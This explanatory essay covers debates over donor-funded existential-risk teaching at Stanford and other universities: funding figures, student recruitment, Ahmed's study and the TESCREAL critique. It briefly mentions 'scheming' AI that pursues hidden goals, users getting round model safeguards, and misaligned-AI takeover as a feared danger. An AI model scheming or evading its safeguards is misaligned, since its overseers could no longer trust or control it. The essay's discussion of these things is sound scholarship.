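# AI ethics scholars' objections to existential-risk framing in campus AI education

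## How existential-risk teaching reached Stanford and other campuses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2019, and on a larger scale since 2022, donors who fear that advanced artificial intelligence poses such a risk have paid for student groups, reading courses and some university teaching about it. Scholars who study AI's current harms object to the donors' influence, to the ideas behind their priorities and to the way this teaching leaves those harms in the background. The most prominent objectors are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who together coined the acronym TESCREAL for the ideas they criticize. Most of their criticism is aimed at AI companies or a whole movement and may not apply to a particular seminar, so it matters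 what people teach on campuses, who teaches it and who pays.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses "AI-Ethics community" for researchers concerned mainly with immediate impacts and "AI-Safety community" for those concerned with existential threats, though both labels are rough and used only for convenience. An ethics researcher might study whether an algorithm that decides who gets a mortgage treats Black applicants worse, and who should answer for it if it does. A safety researcher is more likely to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Safety researchers' larger worry is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) instead distinguishes the two groups by how they approach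 alignment, which safety researchers treat as a problem of control and ethics researchers as a problem of justice.

AI safety and AI ethics overlap in practice. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) maps 3,555 research papers from the two fields and finds several problems that both work on. Some writers also use "AI safety" to mean preventing any harm, so course titles are a poor guide to content. Stanford's "Introduction to AI Safety," for example, contains a good deal of ethics.

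### Stanford, from a freshman class to a student movement

Stanford is at the centre of the argument largely because of Nitasha Tiku's *Washington Post* article of 5 July 2023. Gebru had attacked the funding of AI safety in a *Wired* essay the year before. Tiku's article also includes her complaint of a "hijacked" conversation, which was about the movement in general and not any particular class.

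In the summer of 2017, Steve Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford's medical school, proposed a course on human extinction to Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change. Neither professor specialized in AI. Edwards says he accepted within half an hour. They developed the class for freshmen in 2018 and first taught it in spring 2019, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). It covered four threats: climate change, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Each student researched one of them. In 2020, one student researched a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and another researched whether a misaligned AI system could cause extinction.

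Edwards had expected the AI part of the class to cover surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, problems he called "ultraserious". He told Tiku he soon found that some students were more interested in the possibility that AI would become as smart as humans and destroy them. The class was running before its teachers received their first known grant for it, which somewhat weakens the simplest version of the complaint about money, that donors manufactured the interest. But the students may well have met the idea elsewhere, for instance through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI risk first, and Stanford had an effective altruism club.

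The two teachers disagreed about AI. Luby rearranged his AI lessons to help students see the risks as imminent. In 2023, Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, although the release of ChatGPT had convinced him that AI safety deserved some attention.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative grew out of the class. By June 2020 it had about twenty undergraduates, including former students of the class and members of the effective altruism club, and was about to run a ten-week summer programme in which students proposed a risk to investigate and worked with a mentor. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for Luby and Edwards's educational work in December 2019. A grant of $1.5 million over two years followed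 in January 2021, which Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists as being for student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support. Open Philanthropy also gave the initiative $630,000 in general support, bringing the total to $2.38 million. Tiku wrote that grants of more than $1.5 million had launched the initiative, but the dates suggest that it received a small grant near the start and a much larger one once it was running.

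In spring 2022 the organisers of Stanford's effective altruism club decided to split off a group devoted to AI alone, which became Stanford AI Alignment. Gabriel Mukobi, who had come to effective altruism through animal welfare and at first found it hard to believe that AI could eradicate humanity, described how the group would work in *The Tree of Life*, a plan he posted online that year. Organisers would invite students from across the university to an introductory session with free food and books. Those who signed up would join a reading group, where they would learn and the organisers would test their fit. The promising ones would become core members, with regular one-to-one meetings, weekly coworking sessions and help finding a job in the field. Graduates would come back as mentors. Mukobi's main measure of success was the number of students who went into alignment work only because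 of the group.

The movement calls this activity "field-building", which means recruiting, training and funding people to enter a field. By July 2023, a hundred students had completed the group's introductory or intermediate discussions. This teaching was one stage in a plan to lead students into careers in the field.

According to the plan, the organisers wanted to reach students "without the direct EA association", because effective altruism put some people off and, in Mukobi's view, alignment work did not require its outlook. Tiku noticed that Mukobi's September 2022 email advertising a seminar mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. The omission may have been concealment, or it may have reflected a belief that alignment can be studied without effective altruism. The plan supports the second reading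 at least as well as the first, but a student who answered the email would not have learned where the group came from.

The other passage looks better in context than in Tiku's quotation, but still not entirely good. Mukobi wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", except to ask to speak briefly at the start of their classes. He meant the policy to last only until the group had a more solid reputation. The divide he mentioned was with researchers who make AI more capable, not with ethicists. Still, the policy covered anyone who doubted that alignment was worth working on, so it delayed conversations with the professors best placed to object. In June 2023 Mukobi added a note that the group had diverged significantly from some of these plans.

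### Regular courses, student-led courses and reading groups

Three quite different things go by the name of AI safety teaching, and the debate often merges them.

In a regular faculty course, a university-appointed instructor sets the reading and gives the grades. Luby and Edwards's class is one, and they still offer it every spring for four units, now as COLLEGE 107, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* page. In a student-led course for credit, students choose the reading and run the discussion, and the university counts the units towards a degree. Mukobi's September 2022 email advertised a seminar of this kind. The email offered free boba tea to anyone who came to the half-hour introduction, and it described the stakes as a world free of disease and poverty versus "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment". An extracurricular reading group carries no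 credit or grades, and members can stop going at any time.

At the end of Tiku's article, Edwards announced a fourth Stanford venture, a class on alignment in the computer science department under a new postdoctoral fellow. He said it would be "a regular Stanford class", not one taught by students or outside experts. This was almost certainly CS 120, Introduction to AI Safety. Max Lamparth created that course while he was a postdoctoral fellow at the Existential Risks Initiative and two other Stanford centres, according to Stanford University's *Max Lamparth* page. Luby, Edwards and the computer scientist Clark Barrett advised him. Stanford lists the course as first running in spring 2024, a little later than Edwards had predicted, and again in the autumns of 2024 and 2025.

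The ten-week Stanford course covered much more than rogue AI. The autumn 2025 schedule (Stanford University, 2025) lists sessions on reward functions and human preferences, the effects of training data, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), and how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. It also lists a session called "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype" and one on AI and mental health with two guests from OpenAI. The course description includes fairness. Other guests included Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, on how users get round a model's safeguards, and Deb Raji of Berkeley, a researcher known for auditing commercial AI systems for racial and gender bias. In a syllabus note, the teachers tell students that white men in high-income countries wrote much of the literature on existential risk, and longtermism in particular. They say they have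 deliberately drawn on a broader range of scholars, and they ask students to consider how each author's position informs the argument.

That is close to something Gebru or Torres might have written, and it is on the syllabus of a course that came out of an initiative with Open Philanthropy money. A schedule can't show how much weight each topic received in class, but it does show that a course can have donor support for existential-risk education and also cover present harms. The initiative's course list is further evidence of this, since it also includes a class by Anna Ferl on AI and political power.

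Harvard followed in autumn 2025, when the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught the university's first AI safety course, a graduate class with a demanding mathematical prerequisite. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant urged other universities to copy the course and published its logistics to help them.

Reading groups are easier to start than either kind of credit course. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer curriculum of the MIT student group MAIA, consists of eight weekly meetings in small sections, with no work in between. Participants start with the basics of machine learning, followed by forecasts of progress towards AGI, how training can give a system goals its designers did not intend, and finally technical remedies and policy. Groups like this seldom have to write their own syllabus. Mukobi planned to put most of his recruits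 through a ready-made curriculum, AGI Safety Fundamentals, and Tiku reported that an OpenAI employee had developed the version in use at the time.

On its front page in August 2026, the Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia invited students to an interest meeting with dinner and described itself as "dedicated to mitigating the risks of advanced AI". It called managing these risks one of the most important issues of our time, warned of existential risks if developers proceed without adequate safeguards, and offered members research opportunities, mentors and a path to careers in technical alignment and AI policy. The page did not mention discrimination, surveillance or labour. The founders of a group at UC San Diego (2025) chose a broader scope, registering it to address "the full range of AI risks" and to bring in students from the social sciences. Two groups are too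 few to show what the typical club is like, but they do show that founders can choose a club's scope.

### The money, with the funder's corrections

Tiku's article contained three figures that make the campus effort sound very well funded. An Open Philanthropy staff member responded on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board, correcting what each figure referred to without disputing any of them outright.

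Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. According to the reply, this was about right for the funder's total spending on AI over eight years if its broader work on effective altruism and existential risk was included. Under 5% of the total went to student activities such as groups and courses, which is at most $25 million, or about $3 million a year. Tiku did list think tanks, prizes and research funding among the things the money had bought. But the preceding sentence described philanthropists "recruiting an army of elite college students", so a reader could easily think the whole sum had been spent on recruiting students.

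She also reported that student leaders could receive as much as $80,000 a year. That was the top of Open Philanthropy's published scale for full-time undergraduate organisers in the United States, which started at $45,000. Part-time organisers would receive a proportional amount, and full-time organisers would receive about $14,000 more for health insurance. To get the maximum, a student would have had to take a gap year and organise full-time in an expensive city. Most grants to organisers were far lower.

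The last figure was up to $100,000 a year for a group's expenses. The published terms give a common range of $2,000 to $40,000. In its reply, Open Philanthropy gave one American organiser's budget of about $7,500 as a typical example: $2,800 for food at events, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat. Open Philanthropy chose the example, so it is weak evidence of the average.

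Open Philanthropy (2024) reported spending $5,873,322 on the organiser fellowship from 2022 to April 2024, across more than a hundred places from Yale to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe, or roughly $50,000 for each. The money covered effective altruism and rationality groups as well as AI safety ones. These amounts are small for a foundation of this size but large for a student society, and the funder later acknowledged that paying undergraduates to run one was unusual.

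*Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) announced that stipends for new undergraduate applicants would end after December. Graduate students could still get stipends, and groups could still claim expenses. Eli Rose, who worked on the grants at Open Philanthropy, called it a tough decision. In the funder's surveys, organisers reported that the money had increased their motivation and hours, and that it had made organising possible for some of them. They also reported that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, and some organisers were reluctant to mention them. Rose thought organisers already had unconventional ideas to explain and should not have to defend their pay as well. One reader replied that the change would favour students who could afford to work for nothing, and proposed keeping stipends for those in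 financial need.

Coefficient Giving stopped making small campus grants in July 2025. Its *University Group Funding* page gives 22 July as the closing date and refers AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building nonprofit founded in mid-2024. Under its Pathfinder programme, Kairos offered each new group an initial $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget that the organisers drew up with a mentor. It promised to keep funding at similar levels to before, and it provided more help alongside the money, such as regular calls with experienced organisers, workshops and a library of articles on running a group.

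Pathfinder has since grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years, and said it would use part of its new capacity to seed more groups at top universities and pay regional organisers who each support several groups. Its staff once worried that students would take too long to become useful if powerful AI arrived soon. They now estimate that the most promising people in their programmes start having an impact within five to nine months. In a footnote, they give people dropping out of university to work on AI safety as one reason for this speed.

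Comparing the $50 million grant with the earlier ceiling of $25 million for eight years of student activities doesn't show how much campus funding has grown, because the grant also funds Kairos's other programmes. These include a research mentorship scheme that expects to take well over 500 people in its current round, a residency for people in non-research roles, a series of career workshops and an incubator for new organisations, which Kairos is now starting. The announcement gives no separate figure for campus groups.

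## The objection to who funds and runs the teaching

The objection to the funding is about a series of fairly ordinary decisions. Donors choose existential risk as the problem to work on, then pay students to organise around it and fund much of what those students read. Members who take to the material get help finding jobs, many at organisations the same donors fund. A student can go through much of this process before meeting anyone who disagrees with the donors' choice of problem.

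Gebru's best-known version of this objection appeared in *Wired* in November 2022, the month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and ruined Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, she argued that the movement had shaped the AI research agenda and helped create a race to build harmful systems. Her complaint is about companies and the people who finance them, and she mentions campuses only in passing. Reading groups don't train large models, so her argument applies to teaching only by extension. If funders can influence what researchers work on, they can probably influence what students read, and a club that sends its members to the companies in the race plays some part in it.

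### What Ahmed and her colleagues studied

The research that critics cite most on this point is "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton published in *First Monday* in 2024. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed a tight cluster of people interested in these ideas at AI events. When Bankman-Fried's money arrived in 2022, she wanted to see what it would do for them, she told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

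Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science undergraduate who wants to think about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus organisation that reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, and then finds the online forums where others discuss it. The student goes on to a career in reducing AI risk at a company that builds large language models, and notices only later how much the same community shapes what industry, universities, journalists and policymakers think about AI. The example illustrates the objectors' worry that students who go looking for ethics will find existential risk first.

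*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study by Ahmed's team as an ethnography, a close description of how a group lives and thinks. The team started from the grants of Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, then examined four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities reinforce one another and hold together an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

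None of the four sites is a classroom or a campus club. The authors write that their imaginary student's path approximates a real one, but an imagined case can't show how many students follow that path or how many leave after one meeting. They also chose not to examine neighbouring communities such as AI ethics in depth, so it is hard to know whether close networks and shared jargon are peculiar to AI safety or normal for a young field. The study is good evidence that a well-connected movement supplies newcomers with reading, advice and work, but much weaker evidence about how a seminar affects anyone's beliefs.

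Ahmed has since made the connection to campuses herself. On the philosophy podcast Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that students who start groups tap into a network of philanthropies, fellowships and boot camps that leads to jobs at AI companies. She added that her team's work had partly inspired the *Washington Post*'s reporting on campus AI safety. Tiku's article also quotes her, so the article and the study aren't wholly independent sources. The Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) advertised preliminary findings from her later interviews, which were with people already working on alignment. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* applies the original study to research and policymaking. Students' own experience remains the least documented part of the subject.

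### Why donors chose this problem

Open Philanthropy's main reply is that hardly anyone else would pay. It began to prioritise existential risk from AI in 2016, when the subject offered little money or status, according to its co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky. Its spokesman Mike Levine told Tiku that others had neglected the risks partly because they seemed speculative, and compared the work to the funder's grants on pandemics before the coronavirus. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, similarly says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

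The reply was good in 2016 but is much weaker now. Ahmed points out that career advisers in the movement recommended AI safety because it was important, tractable and neglected, and that it is no longer neglected. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Defenders can still say that far more people work on making AI more powerful than on making it safe, which is an argument for funding safety research but doesn't settle whether donors still need to create student demand for it.

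Levine also said that algorithmic racism deserves a robust response and that, like the larger risks, it stems from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. This is true of some cases, such as a hiring program that picks up a bias nobody wanted. But when a company trains a model on artists' work without paying them, one of the complaints in Tiku's article, the system may be doing what its makers intended. A course built around alignment could therefore miss such harms even if everyone teaching it cared about them.

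A different reply is that a donor's motive doesn't make a claim false. This is correct, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the possibility of an AI catastrophe because of who pays for the reading groups. But funding does bear on how carefully a student should check a claim. When Ahmed presented her research at Princeton, a colleague, Molly Crockett, asked whether AI safety had anything like the disclosures required for tobacco-funded research. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had instead seen forum users suggest that people omit or play down a connection to effective altruism. She also described computer science professors who took Future Fund money to get out of a semester's teaching without asking what the fund was for.

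Mukobi's seminar email, which did not mention effective altruism, may be an example. Either way, the reply about motive does not answer the complaint about disclosure. That complaint is also the easiest to address, since an organiser can tell students who funds the seminar.

### Recruitment and the reading list

Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that money was creating a "funnel" to pull scientists and policy people into one ideology. Mukobi, who saw nothing wrong with a funnel, had used the same word two years earlier as the official name for the reading-group stage of his plan.

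The plan combines teaching and recruiting in a one-hour introductory session, which would end with a call to sign up for a fundamentals programme. The draft invitation said that transformative AI could arrive within students' lifetimes and that a lot of evidence suggested it would go badly by default. Mukobi called this placeholder text and promised to work on it. Even so, the draft opens by assuming claims that a seminar might be expected to examine.

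The recruitment charge holds up only in that a club that measures its success by alignment careers has an interest in its members finding the case for alignment persuasive. University departments recruit too, and few people object when a chemistry professor hopes freshmen will become chemists, but a student can major in chemistry without accepting any disputed forecast.

Organisers reply that attendance is voluntary. Mukobi expected many students to discover in the reading group that they didn't want to work in AI safety, and he thought it would be wrong to push them. Voluntary attendance answers any suggestion of coercion, but it does less to address the worry that students hear only one side. People who find the arguments weak are the most likely to leave, and the organisers then choose core members from those who stay, so a group can become more uniform without any pressure. Some people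 who do this kind of outreach have also worried that newcomers come to believe in the risk without having heard strong counterarguments.

Mukobi's temporary policy of not seeking out "unaligned AI professors" mattered more because the reading came from the movement's online forums. Edwards observed that these forums work as a kind of peer review, in which authors revise their posts after reading the comments. He liked how readable the results were but thought they escaped expert vetting, which he called "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out."

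Transformer reaches a similar verdict, even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Its article warns that researchers who share funders, offices, friends and sometimes partners can mistake groupthink for truth. It cites a paper comparing research on "scheming" AI, meaning AI that pursues hidden goals, with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see. The article also reports three reasons that researchers outside universities gave Krueger in 2023 for not publishing at academic conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

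Some of this can be fairly defended. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he thinks is like three years at the frontier. Most machine learning researchers now post papers before review, and reviewing in computer science is often poor. It is also unsurprising that alignment researchers set up elsewhere when some academics treated their field as a cult. Ahmed's critics could point out that her own study has a comparable history. Metcalf and his co-editor, Jenna Burrell, gathered papers about power in AI that had struggled to get into other venues, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. Researchers whom mainstream venues won't publish tend to create their own, and the risk of hearing too little disagreement there is about the same whatever they believe.

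The account that students meet is less uniform than Ahmed's word "monoculture" implies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field, and its author found more opposition than expected to the standard view that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI. An introductory reading list may or may not include that disagreement. Some organisers do invite doubt. The Global Challenges Project, which ran free three-day workshops on existential risk, told students on its homepage that they were right to be sceptical. That is welcome, but hearing from a sceptic throughout a workshop would be a different experience.

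### What faculty courses change

Regular courses are the best answer to the charge that donors and student organisers control the reading. In *COS 598A* at Princeton, Henderson (2025) asks students whether current safeguards are sufficient and how to improve them. The Harvard course that Barak (2025) describes covers societal as well as technical questions, as does Stanford's. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, demand for the Harvard course was high, with 274 people filling in the interest form, and its syllabus and lectures are public. Outsiders who suspect indoctrination can therefore check the material themselves.

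Students there also had to reproduce the results of important safety papers. This tests a field's claims better than discussing them over dinner, because if a result doesn't replicate, students have a reason to doubt it even if no organiser has questioned it.

The professor's independence doesn't entirely keep the network out of the course. Barak's *Learnings from AI safety course so far* lists confirmed guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety nonprofits METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, as well as speakers from OpenAI. They are obvious people to invite because they do much of the work the course covers, but they also come from the organisations where the movement's graduates go to work. Stanford's invitation to Deb Raji shows that a teacher can also find speakers outside those organisations.

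### From the club to the job

The link between teaching and employment is the best documented one. Mukobi promised core members that the group would do everything it could to get them an "impactful job in AI alignment". Tiku describes Open Philanthropy's strategy as building a pipeline of young people who would join top companies and push for change from inside. Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law had co-founded one such company, Anthropic.

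The donors who pay for the training often do pay for the jobs at the nonprofits too. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and that a small circle of donors close to effective altruism funds many of the training programmes. The claim is less accurate for other employers. The job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, has listed posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government, which have ample funding from other sources.

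Mukobi considered that his pipeline might produce as many people who make AI more powerful as people who make it safer. He expected close supervision to prevent this, but judged the plan worthwhile even if it didn't, because he thought one more safety researcher would do more good than one more capabilities researcher would do harm. Someone who shares his estimate of the stakes may find this reasonable. To Gebru, it would mean that a club founded to prevent a disaster was supplying workers to the race she complained about in her essay, so her criticism of the industry applies almost directly to campus recruiting.

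### What participants say

In 2026 *34th Street Magazine*, the University of Pennsylvania's student magazine, published *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, which includes interviews with several young people who had been through effective altruism clubs and fellowships. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's club, says she found the ideas interesting but quit because she disliked "how instrumental I felt". The mentors the movement provided seemed to her inclined to proselytise, and she found it hard to introduce the ideas without implying that students should choose their careers based on them.

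Samuel Ratnam gave the most damaging description of the teaching, though he is the least disaffected source. He said the worksheets at Non-Trivial, a fellowship for high school students, feel as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and that he later returned as a facilitator and tried to win over others. He now does alignment research and lives with other people in AI safety. His case could show that the method works, or only that someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still think the ideas are good.

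Evan Osgood heard alignment researchers speak at the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme for teenagers funded by Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, and became convinced that the problem was serious. He also learned there that the world had only about a hundred AI safety researchers. Donors use this neglect to justify their grants, and here it also gave a teenager a reason to join. Osgood now studies attacks on language models at Penn and volunteers his data skills to a charity for Ukrainian refugees, so the fellowship doesn't seem to have narrowed his interests much. Another Atlas participant, whom the magazine calls by the pseudonym Alice, withdrew from the community after three men there challenged her feminist beliefs, one of them until she cried. Her account is about how people treated her rather than the AI curriculum, but it is relevant to who stays long enough to shape the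 next group.

Hazem Hassan, who revived Penn's effective altruism club, said openly that organisers recruit because persuading others multiplies the good that one person could do. He also hoped the club would be fun. These are individual accounts chosen by a journalist, and they concern effective altruism clubs and programmes for high school students, not university AI safety courses. They show that some participants felt used and that others were persuaded by arguments they still accept, but they don't show which experience is more common.

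### Critics who want faster AI

Investors and officials who want fewer restrictions on AI also attack the movement's funding and its talk of extinction. Tiku's article quotes Gebru's complaint and then mentions the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who says that hyping such fears will impede progress. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. A reader who saw only their shared claim, that rich donors have exaggerated a speculative danger, might mistake Gebru, Andreessen and Sacks for allies.

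Gebru and Andreessen both object to talk of extinction, but they want nearly opposite things. Gebru objects that it drowns out calls to remedy the harms AI systems already do, and those remedies would mostly mean more constraints on companies. Andreessen objects that it leads to any constraints at all. Adding Gebru's and Ahmed's work to a safety syllabus would partly meet Gebru's objection, but it would give Andreessen a second set of arguments for regulation to dispute.

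## The TESCREAL argument about where the ideas come from

Complaints about donors don't explain why those donors came to care so much about AI and extinction, but Gebru and Torres offer a historical explanation. In "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in April 2024 in the same journal as Ahmed's study, they argue that the goal of building AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They address their advice to researchers, so applying the paper to a course means extending its argument.

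The two authors came to the subject from opposite sides. Gebru studies algorithmic bias and founded DAIR, a research institute meant to counter the influence of large technology companies. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event with both authors, she said she first heard talk of saving humanity from AI more than a decade earlier. She thought it was ridiculous but could ignore it because the people involved were on the fringe. Torres was one of those people, a longtermist who worked on existential risk for years. Torres gave three reasons for leaving: reading scholars who weren't white men, finding the philosophical case for longtermism weaker than expected, and learning how earlier utopian movements had turned violent.

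Torres proposed the acronym while they were drafting the paper, because repeating seven long names made it almost unreadable. These are the seven, simplified from the guide to the paper by Globaia:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to re-engineer themselves into something "posthuman", with longer lives and greater abilities.
- Extropianism: a libertarian form of transhumanism, and the first organised one, which hoped for growth and intelligence without limit.
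- Singularitarianism: self-improving AI will overtake people and change the world faster than they can follow.
- Cosmism: posthumans and AI systems should spread through space and remake the universe.
- Rationalism: people can train themselves to reason better, the aim of the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong.
- Effective altruism: the movement behind Stanford's club, which began with global poverty before many members turned to AI.
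- Longtermism: an offshoot of effective altruism, which puts the far future first because most people who will ever live may live then.

### From eugenics to the AGI race

The history starts with Francis Galton, whose followers tried to improve the population by encouraging people with supposedly desirable traits to have children and stopping those they judged unfit. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper. The second wave emerged in the 1990s, after genetic engineering and other biotechnology had made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation.

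Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres explains the connection as a change of ambition, from using breeding or technology to produce the best possible human to creating something beyond humans.

This part of the history is well documented, but its moral weight depends on how broadly one defines "eugenics". Some bioethicists apply the word to embryo screening during fertility treatment, which is legal and routine in Britain and the United States, while most people associate it with forced sterilisation. Torres accepts that modern transhumanism is "liberal" eugenics, which leaves the choice to individuals, but expects it would restrict freedom in practice.

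The later ideologies share people and institutions with the earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom later helped found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky hired Ben Goertzel, who founded modern cosmism and popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel got the term from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind.

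Gebru and Torres's central causal claim is that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, even though many people in the race don't hold them. There is good evidence for this at the start of the race. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres points out that Yudkowsky co-founded the conference that helped DeepMind get its first funding from the investor Peter Thiel.

The evidence that these ideologies explain why companies keep spending is weaker. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a 2023 Truthdig article, Torres conceded that Microsoft and Google want profits, but called the ideologies "no less integral". A history of the founders' beliefs can't establish that, because it can't show what the same companies would have done with different founders and the same profits on offer. Torres has since challenged sceptics such as the philosopher Seth Lazar to explain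 the race without referring to all seven ideologies. The sceptics would probably struggle to give a full history of the race's origins without most of the seven, but a full history also includes things that made little difference to the outcome.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the prejudices of the first wave persist. They cite prominent figures who approve of the work of Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and intelligence, and a scoring system tested by the Centre for Effective Altruism that, according to a former member of the movement, took points off people with an IQ of 100. And in a 2002 paper Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children, as an existential risk. These examples are damning about the people involved, but they don't show how common such attitudes are among the thousands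 who have joined since, let alone among students at a reading group.

Finally, Gebru and Torres argue that a company that presents AGI as a danger to humanity can call itself a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products and avoids answering for the harm. They propose building systems for defined tasks instead. A hospital can test a tumour-detection program on scans that doctors have already diagnosed, but a system meant to do anything can't be tested this fully, because nobody can list everything people will ask of it.

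I think this is the paper's most useful argument for an engineering class, and its strength doesn't depend on Huxley's connection to eugenics.

Safety researchers share Gebru and Torres's worry that nobody knows how to test general systems properly. They mostly respond by looking for better tests, whereas Gebru and Torres would rather people didn't build such systems.

### Why the doomers and the accelerationists share a bundle

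Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Torres puts both in the TESCREAL bundle because, in Torres's account, they want much the same future, in which posthumans live indefinitely and colonise space, and differ mainly over the probability of disaster. Gebru adds that fear of AI catastrophe has repeatedly led people to found more AGI companies. Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI after Google bought DeepMind, and some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic. Musk signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause and then announced his own AI company.

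If Gebru and Torres are right, a safety course may teach students to make AGI go well without asking whether anyone should build it. Someone who thinks of safety and acceleration as opposites will instead see the course as a counterweight to the industry.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works mostly on AI safety, used to find the pairing absurd. In his reply, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he grants that there are some signs in its favour. The heads of the three leading labs signed a statement about extinction risk and kept racing, and safety researchers long avoided talk of slowing down for fear of looking like Luddites. But he still regards ethics and safety researchers as natural allies against people who want no restraints. A student who followed Yudkowsky's advice today would not build AGI, whatever Yudkowsky hopes for in the distant future.

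### What a course could take from the paper

A teacher could start with the origin of the term "existential risk". Torres wrote in Truthdig that Bostrom first defined it in transhumanist terms, then widened the definition to include the utilitarian concern with the total amount of value in the future. Students might then ask what counts as a permanent loss of humanity's "prospects", and whether it would be a catastrophe if people lived contentedly on Earth for a million years and never became posthuman. Extinction is bad on almost any view, but whether the other outcomes covered by the definition are bad depends on what sort of future one wants.

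A course could also make the moral assumptions in its set texts explicit. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain 10^58 digital people. An action that reduced the chance of losing that future by one in 10^40 would therefore have an expected gain of 10^18 lives, more than half a billion times the 1.3 billion people whom Torres counts as living in poverty. The result depends on treating possible people like existing ones and on trusting expected values when the probabilities are tiny, and students can reject either assumption.

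The case for worrying about AI may hold up without the longtermist argument. Ozy Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that people who worry about AI generally expect the danger to come well before 2100 and don't rely on one-in-a-billion chances. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public, because it is simpler to say that AI might kill everyone now alive within years. A teacher could present only the simpler argument and see whether the class still finds it persuasive.

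"AGI" may also not name a single thing that a class can study. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) show that definitions of AGI embody different values. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which excludes unpaid work. One proposed test requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million, and another requires it to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. A forecast that AGI will arrive by some date means little unless the forecaster specifies a definition. This disagreement doesn't rule out danger, since a system could be dangerous without meeting any of the definitions.

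Stanford's course already does some of this, since its students learn who wrote the literature on existential risk. For the rest, a reading list could reasonably start with Torres's reasons for leaving longtermism.

### Stanford AI Alignment and "Superintelligence"

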